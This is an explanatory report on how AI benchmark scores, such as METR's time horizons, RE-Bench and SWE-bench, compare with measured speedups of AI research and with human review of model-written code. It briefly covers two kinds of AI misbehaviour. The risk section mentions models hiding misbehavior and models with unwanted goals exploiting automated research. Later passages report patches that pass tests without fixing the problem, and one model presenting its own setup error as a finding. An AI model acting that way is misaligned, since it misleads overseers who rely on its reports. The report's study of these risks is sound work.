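# Benchmark Scores and Measured Speedups of AI Research

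## The quantities that lie between a benchmark score and faster AI research

AI research and development is the work of making AI systems more capable. Researchers think of a change to how a model learns, write the code to try it, run the experiment on large numbers of chips, read the results and decide what to try next. Leading AI companies now give a growing part of this work to their own models, often before releasing them to the public. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 of how much this speeds up the field appear to conflict.

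The measured ability of AI models rose exponentially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports ability as a "time horizon", a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The news site Understanding AI gives time horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), three hours for OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

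*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) on internal data and staff interviews. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers credited much of the change to AI itself.

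The discrepancy arises partly because the programmers in the trial had only the models of early 2025. But the three numbers also describe different things. A time horizon describes how a model performs alone on test problems. The trial timed people at their jobs, and the assessment of Anthropic concerned how quickly one generation of models improves on the last.

### Five quantities

A chain of five quantities connects a benchmark score to faster AI research. In the table, "compute" means calculation, and "training compute" is the amount of calculation used to make a model.

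| Quantity | Definition | Studies that measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A model's result on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule; the time horizon restates such results in human working time | Test runs of the model, with skilled people timed on the same tasks for comparison |
| Task speedup | The time a person needs for a given task without AI, divided by the time needed with it | Randomized trials on real work |
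| Researcher speedup | The factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total useful output, as if the person worked that much faster at everything | Staff surveys, and inference from records of code written or hours spent |
| Compute efficiency | How little training compute it takes to reach a given level of performance; better methods raise it | Comparisons of models that developers trained with different amounts of compute |
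| Growth in model capability | The rate at which new models improve, usually on an index that combines many benchmarks; dividing it by an earlier baseline rate gives the progress speedup | Trend lines through successive models |

A task speedup below 1 is a slowdown. The 19% increase in the trial corresponds to a task speedup of 1/1.19, or about 0.84.

Each quantity affects the one below it in the table, but also depends on factors that AI assistance doesn't change, so no single measurement can stand in for all of them. For this reason, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed fourteen measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, and argued that the strengths of one can offset the weaknesses of another.

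### An invented researcher

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them, or 40%, writing code. A typical piece of code takes her an hour by hand. She then starts using an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, running code and using tools. With the agent, she spends 20 minutes on each piece, describing the job, waiting and checking the result. If the agent's code is always usable, the task speedup is 60/20, or 3.

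Suppose instead that the agent succeeds half the time, and that she writes the code herself whenever it fails. Her average time per piece is then 20 minutes plus half of 60, or 50 minutes, and the task speedup drops to 1.2. If she works on a project where checking is slow, so that each attempt takes her 35 minutes instead of 20, the average rises to 65 minutes and she would be faster without the agent, even though the benchmark score is still 50%.

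Nobody can calculate a speedup from a time horizon alone. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explained that the conversion would require data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand, for tasks of a given length and a model of a given horizon. Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that people can delegate, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take more labor to fix. Some work is worth delegating only at success rates of 98% or more. Benchmark tasks are also mostly self-contained and clearly specified, while a researcher's own tasks often depend on months of accumulated knowledge about one codebase.

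If the favorable case holds and all her coding goes three times as fast, the 16 hours she spends on it would shrink to 5 hours and 20 minutes. The other 24 hours, which she spends reading, planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues, would stay the same. The work of last month's typical week would then take 29 hours and 20 minutes, about 27% less time, for an overall speedup of 40/29.3, or about 1.36.

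In general, if coding takes a fraction *p* of the week and AI makes it *s* times as fast, then

speedup on the week's work = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). For this researcher the ceiling is 1.67, which she would reach only if coding took no time at all. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law, after the analogous limit on how much a computer system gains from speeding up one component. If AI also made the other 24 hours of her week one and a half times as fast, while coding was still three times as fast, the overall speedup would be 1.88, more than she could get from faster coding alone.

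The height of the ceiling therefore depends on whether the rest of the job stays out of AI's reach, and experts disagree about that. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, where participants held several incompatible views. In one, some activities resist automation and hold everything else to a manageable pace. In another, faster progress soon produces models that can do those activities too, and the ceiling keeps rising. Another possibility is that research keeps generating new kinds of work that only people can do, so progress may be very fast and people remain central to it.

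### What she does with the time she saves

The figure of 1.36 assumes that the researcher does the same work as before and goes home on Thursday afternoon. In practice she will find something else to do, and this makes the researcher speedup harder to pin down than the arithmetic suggests. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) separated three measures that people often run together:

- **Speedup on old tasks** compares the time with and without AI for the work she did before AI arrived. For the invented researcher it is 1.36.
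- **Speedup on new tasks** makes the same comparison for the work she does now. Suppose she still codes for 16 hours a week and turns out three times as much code. Doing that week's work by hand would have taken 48 hours of coding and 24 of everything else, so the ratio is 72/40, or 1.8.
- **Speedup in value** is the increase in what her work is worth, and it is what "researcher speedup" means here. It normally lies between the other two.

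The researcher's overall speedup lies between the two estimates because she gains something from spending more time on work that has become faster, but the extra code is less useful to her than the code she would have written anyway. The exact value depends on how well additional code can substitute for additional thinking. If output is a weighted product of the two (a Cobb-Douglas function), as economists commonly assume, the speedup is 3 to the power 0.4, or about 1.55.

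So one person with one tool has a speedup of 1.36, 1.55 or 1.8, depending on which question is asked. The spread widens as AI improves. METR worked through a case in which writing a document always takes an hour, while a code change that once took five hours now takes one. If the worker's time is split evenly between the two, the three measures are 1.67, 2.24 and 3. METR's staff use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Such work can show an enormous speedup on new tasks but add very little value. The three measures come in this order when people know where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly. If they misjudge, the order can reverse.

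The wording of a survey question matters for the same reason. Someone who answers "how much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?" is reporting the speedup on new tasks, which is usually the highest of the three. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about a survey of Anthropic's staff, offers a stricter test. It defines the researcher speedup as the number X at which a company would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have all its employees work X times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. This differs from asking how many extra staff the AI is worth. A company with four times the staff gets less done than one whose existing staff work four times as fast, because many research steps have to wait for earlier ones to finish.

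### From researchers to models

Even if researchers across a whole laboratory really worked 1.55 times as fast, their methods would not improve 1.55 times as fast. Testing ideas requires chips, so a faster researcher with the same chips spends more of the week waiting for results or runs smaller experiments. Compute efficiency grows with both labor and the compute available for experiments, and AI assistance mainly adds labor.

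The speedup shrinks again between better methods and better models, because models also improve when companies train with more compute, and that compute grows at the same pace however quickly researchers work. Cotra (2026) uses this reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to argue that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers there by much more than a factor of two.

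Confusing progress speedup with researcher speedup has already made two compatible claims look contradictory. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its overall progress. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from Anthropic's code output that AI had probably made its researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa pointed out that the claims can both be right, because the first concerns progress speedup and the second concerns researcher speedup.

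Measurements of compute efficiency and model capability are the most informative about the pace of progress, but on their own they are weak evidence of its cause. A randomized trial can isolate the effect of AI on a task because chance alone decides when people may use AI. When a company's models begin to improve faster, AI assistance is one possible cause, but so are more chips, more staff and a lucky discovery. Chan and colleagues raised this problem for compute efficiency, where gains can come from larger training runs as well as from better ideas.

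### Why fast automation counts as a danger

Faster research would bring the benefits of AI sooner, but human oversight, safety research and public policy may not speed up with it. Toner and colleagues described two risks. The first is that people understand and control less of the research as AI does more of it, because there is more output to review, less time to review it and strong competitive pressure to move on. The second is that, as models improve faster, researchers, executives, governments and the public have less time to notice and respond to a dangerous ability, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Safety research may not keep up even if AI accelerates it too. Chan and colleagues suggested that safety could be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure, particularly if models conceal misbehavior. Laws and retraining programs, which already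 take years, may also fall behind. In the most extreme scenario, better models build still better ones until people have no real part in the process, and models with unwanted goals could then use it to pursue those goals.

None of this is certain, and Chan and colleagues noted that automation could also strengthen oversight by freeing researchers to do more checking and by leaving detailed logs of work that would go unrecorded if humans did it. The workshop participants differed widely on how likely the extreme scenario is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now.

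A warning measure is meant to leave time for that preparation by showing that automation is approaching a dangerous level while a company can still tighten security, add oversight or slow down, and a government can still step in. Some companies have written such trigger points into their safety policies. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

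The measures in this chain that move earliest tend to be the least reliable. Benchmarks can serve as leading indicators because a model has to be able to do a task before anyone relies on it for that task, but they provide the least evidence about real work. Records from inside companies reflect real work but tend to lag. Toner and colleagues gave the example of employment: a company could sideline its researchers well before its hiring figures changed. Much of this information is also secret, so research inside a company could accelerate greatly with few outward signs. Even good data might not settle the argument. At the workshop, those who expected explosive progress could treat any obstacle as temporary, and those who expected a plateau could reply that the tasks AI had mastered so far were the easy ones to automate.

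## Benchmark scores on coding and research tasks

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks a model solves. These scores are hard to compare across benchmarks. They also stop being useful at saturation, when models solve nearly every task and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. METR's time horizon addresses the comparison problem by converting a score into hours of skilled human work. Forecasters rely on it heavily. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

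A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though people often take it to mean that the model works for two hours. A model that succeeds is usually much faster.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The method starts with a set of tasks that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in a March 2025 paper, using 170 such tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips.

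METR then times people on the tasks. Its testers are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. For the original paper, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three people need one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the time.

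METR runs each model on each task about eight times and counts every run as a pass or a failure. Some tasks produce a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs. For those, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. METR assumes that a model's chance of success on a task depends on the task's human time *t* as follows:

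chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from 1 toward 0 as the logarithm of *t* rises. For each model, *h* and *β* are the values that best fit the curve to that model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*).

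Suppose a model passes 80% of its runs on half-hour tasks and 20% of its runs on eight-hour tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is two hours, which is four times half an hour and a quarter of eight hours. The curve through both points has *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1. With these values, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, for the half-hour tasks and 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, for the eight-hour tasks. The model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour, which is four times shorter. That ratio is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

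The steepness of the curve strongly affects the estimated horizon. If the model also failed a few very easy tasks, those failures could flatten the curve to *β* = 0.5 while it still passed through 80% at half an hour. The 50% horizon would then be 30 minutes times 16, or eight hours, even though the model had become worse. METR (2026) showed in a note on modelling choices that this happens with real data. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people only minutes or seconds. When METR replaced all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

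### From one hour to 27 hours

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time of the founding paper. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and found a nearly straight line, with the horizon doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.4 each year.

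Part of the improvement came from agents learning to recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work. In 32 failed runs by o1, a year newer, they found only two such cases, and half of the failures came from giving up too early.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. By these estimates, horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. The table gives some of the estimates. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and follow a correction to METR's fitting procedure that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

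| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Top of interval divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
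| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h | 5.5 |

METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. It reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

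November's 27-hour horizon can't be compared directly with Opus 4.6's twelve hours, because a horizon depends on the tasks as well as the model. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours on the kind of software task METR was then using, and doubted that her colleagues could build enough such tasks to measure it. The November figure can't show whether she was right. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) also points out that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, which makes the figure less certain than the early ones.

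### Saturation and error bars

METR computes its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws tasks and runs at random from its own data and refits the curve to measure how much the horizon varies. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because few tasks were hard enough for the model to fail. The set contained 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, none of them longer than 30. By Cotra's count, the model solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time and four reliably. With so little data on tasks that the model usually fails, METR can't estimate precisely where the curve crosses 50%.

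Adding tasks narrows the interval for a while. The January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which cut the top of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval for Opus 4.6, which came out a few weeks later, was wider than before. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks because long tasks are expensive to time. Two attempts at each of 100 forty-hour tasks would take 8,000 hours of skilled work, more than three times all the human testing in the founding paper.

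The choice of statistical method also matters more near saturation. METR tried about a dozen other ways to fit the curve, and reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Errors in the human times add further uncertainty. By METR's analysis, 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Most of these adjustments leave the estimate inside the published interval, which is wide.

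High reliability is even harder to measure. METR calculated that estimating a 99% time horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in them. In January 2026, its full set contained 228 tasks.

### Reanalysis of the trend

Uncertainty about each model's horizon does not necessarily make the growth rate uncertain. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double, and the line on the logarithmic plot would move up but keep the same slope.

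*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and supports this. It accounts for people's failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the guesswork in the human times for tasks that nobody completed, all of which METR's own calculation ignores. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up on a task after six hours is evidence that it takes longer than that.

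Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope, and there are two candidates. METR has mostly estimated the length of its longest tasks instead of timing them, and its researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent bias in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler suggested that METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short. He could not test this without more data from METR.

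Equal steps on the plot may not represent equal gains in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty mostly does rise this way, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that moves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's plot shows both as a factor of ten. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, their curve nearly matched METR's. But they warned that difficulty could also rise unusually slowly or steeply with human time on tasks longer than today's.

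The past trend is therefore fairly well established, but it is of little help in predicting future growth. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online analysis of the January 2026 data, four growth curves fit equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Benchmarks of AI research

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 to test the engineering side of AI research directly. It has seven machine learning tasks, each with a nominal length of eight hours, and five of them are in the January 2026 set. A model passes a task if it matches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. METR's results for two successive Claude models, released less than three months apart, show how quickly models saturated the benchmark. The table leaves out the one task that Opus 4.5 already passed every time.

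| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5, runs passed | Opus 4.6, runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model to chat, using reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Get a language model to solve programming contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Work out a scaling law from small training runs | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with damaged embeddings (its internal codes for words) | 50% | 100% |

These few tasks, which are public, had a large effect on the horizon of Opus 4.6. When METR recalculated the horizon on private tasks alone, it dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. One possible reason for the larger drop is that Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR concluded that the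 scores looked legitimate and that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at optimization tasks, in which the model tries changes and checks whether a number improves.

AI companies have their own similar suites and publish the results in system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that accompany a new model. METR cited the research tasks in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 as further evidence that the model is strong at optimization. These tasks resemble a good part of AI research, where people spend much of their time making training faster or reducing a loss, but the task's writer has already decided what is worth optimizing and how to measure it.

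### Tasks that need judgment

The November 2026 update added some tasks that depend on those decisions. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

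Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the designs models produced a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and those of newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These ratings can't be used to calculate a doubling time. METR also has only a few such tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Still, designing evaluations is a part of AI research that METR's staff do every week, so this result is more relevant to automating research than another high coding score.

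The way companies train their models may explain the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on tasks and receives a reward for each success, which works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and cautioned that capabilities in other areas may not have accelerated as much. Benchmarks also favor tasks that a program can grade. METR noted that companies can train on any such task, so a benchmark made of them will tend to overstate performance elsewhere.

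METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) applied the method to areas outside software, such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. The data were noisy, but on the whole they pointed to a similar trend. However, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

### What the tasks leave out

Even in software, an agent's time horizon depends heavily on how clearly the goal is specified, and METR's tasks have clear goals. Cotra pointed out that in early 2026 agents were already writing programs that would take a person weeks or months, such as a C compiler, when the job was extremely well specified. She put the time horizon for such work at over 100 hours, compared with twelve hours for METR's ordinary tasks. Goals vaguer than METR's would shorten the horizon.

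Kwa and colleagues looked for this effect by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including novelty, limited resources and changing surroundings. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length. But success rates on both rose at a similar pace over time, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks, so messiness seems to delay success more than prevent it. None of the tasks was as messy as a real research project, so the finding may not apply to real research.

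The tasks also leave out work on large existing codebases. To test the effect of familiarity with the code, Kwa and colleagues used a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. On that evidence, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on work that takes a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. Passing the tests is also a lower standard than a maintainer's, since reviewers reject much of the code that passes. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on work from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

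Benchmarks also favor work with quick feedback. In the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read, agents struggled when they got no feedback on their progress or had to seek out information. A scorer that returns a result within minutes removes much of that difficulty. In AI research, a large training run may take weeks to produce a result, and a mistake at the start can waste the whole run.

Finally, METR's tasks are for one worker. None involves talking to a manager or dividing work among colleagues, although most projects that last months need both. It is unclear how much this limits what can be predicted from the horizon. Cotra argued that long projects are easier to split up than short ones, because a month of programming divides into parts that different people can do at once, while an hour of debugging can't usefully be shared. If agents could reliably handle 80-hour pieces, then a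 team of them, with some acting as managers, might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding of the whole that isn't written down in any plan, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough to do without that understanding might itself take two months.

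## Human review of work that passes automatic tests

Most coding benchmarks count a model's work as correct if it passes a set of tests, short programs that run the new code and compare its output with the right answer. The people who need the code usually want more than that. In an open-source project, anyone can read the code and propose a change by submitting a "pull request". A maintainer of the project reads it and either merges it into the main code or sends it back. Maintainers may send back working code if it is hard to read, lacks documentation or comes without tests of its own.

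### Eighteen tasks from two projects

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review on 18 tasks from the randomized trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python project of 100,000 lines. The tasks had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji. The human author had written 26 tests for this function.

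METR gave the tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked alone and never saw the tests. METR discarded the runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. The agent's code passed every test in 38% (±19 percentage points) of the remaining runs, which is roughly the rate expected for tasks of this length from the model's one-hour time horizon.

METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests, four of which had passed the tests. None was fit to merge unchanged. The table shows how often each fault occurred.

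| Fault | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every pull request had at least three of the five faults, and 20% had all five. Apart from errors in the core function, the faults were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. Four passing cases are too few to establish this pattern, but they give no reason to think that a model that passes more tests will also write better documentation.

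METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring one of these pull requests up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The second figure is about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the whole job. Both are rough guesses that METR's staff, who don't maintain either project, made by comparing the agent's code with the finished human version.

### Maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench patches

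METR's second study was larger and used SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the benchmark consists of 500 real problems, mostly bugs, from twelve Python projects. A model receives the code from before the fix and the users' description of the problem, then writes a patch. The scoring program runs the tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass, and tests that passed before, which should still pass. Annotators judged that about 90% of the problems would each take an engineer who knew the code an hour or less. A patch can pass all of these tests and still introduce a bug that none of them covers.

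METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the twelve projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, without being told who or what had written each patch. METR asked them to review as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests, the fault it had found in all four passing pull requests in the earlier comparison. They also worked without the automatic checks that a project usually runs on each pull request, because METR could not keep these working on the old versions of the code.

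Reviewers disagree with one another, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic scoring, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. The difference appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest.

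Automatic tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI has pointed out that the tests in a pull request may be too strict, because their author wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. To look for such cases, METR showed the maintainers 31 failed patches covering 27 problems, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. The sample wasn't random, but it suggests that the tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct patches too rarely to offset the incorrect ones they accept.

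The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Acceptances barely rose with Claude Opus 4. Many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where OpenAI's GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

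METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon, automatic tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

The individual figures are uncertain. SWE-bench has few long tasks and gives human times only as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, so METR had to extend the curves beyond the data. METR was confident only that automatic scoring makes the time horizons much too long.

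### Epoch AI's own work

Tests can check software patches, but much of a researcher's output, such as a plan for an experiment or a summary of its results, can only be scored by having somebody read it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how Epoch AI used this approach to evaluate models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

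Epoch graded the work by hand against the criteria it would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), reports that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong repeated the exercise with their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 17, 2026). Again, none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

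The November results also show that a general index is a poor guide to performance on a particular job. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. In a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.2's score as 174, a record at the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's score is roughly the same.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average on Epoch's work |
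|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Between the two rounds, Anthropic's model gained 17 points on Epoch's work, while OpenAI's gained none despite rising several points on the index. This is likely in part because models with different strengths can reach the same total. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind on its software benchmarks. Using a different set of tasks can also reverse the order. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis tested recent models on 206 professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Because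 Epoch's test has so few tasks, the 17 points are better evidence that an index can hide large differences than that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. On research tasks, Hong found that they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. In one example from the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. The code ran, so ordinary tests would not have caught the mistake.

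The points a model meets may be the easy ones, so an average of 65% doesn't mean that the work is 65% of the way to automation. Hong and colleagues noted that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had handed it in. But nothing passed partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks, since a test that removes tasks once models can do them will keep showing that models fail. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

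### How much of the divergence this explains

Human review lowers benchmark results substantially, but there is little evidence that it changes their trend. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about six times shorter when judged by maintainers than when judged by automatic tests. A sixfold gap is between two and three doublings, which is a delay of a little under a year at the rate METR measured for models released since 2023 (one doubling every 131 days). If the ratio stays the same, work that people would accept improves as fast as the scores do, but from a lower starting point.

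For a lasting divergence, the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance would have to widen. In the maintainer study, adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which had never held the top score on the benchmark, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. At scikit-learn, the gap narrowed. METR called this weak evidence. All five models are now more than a year old.

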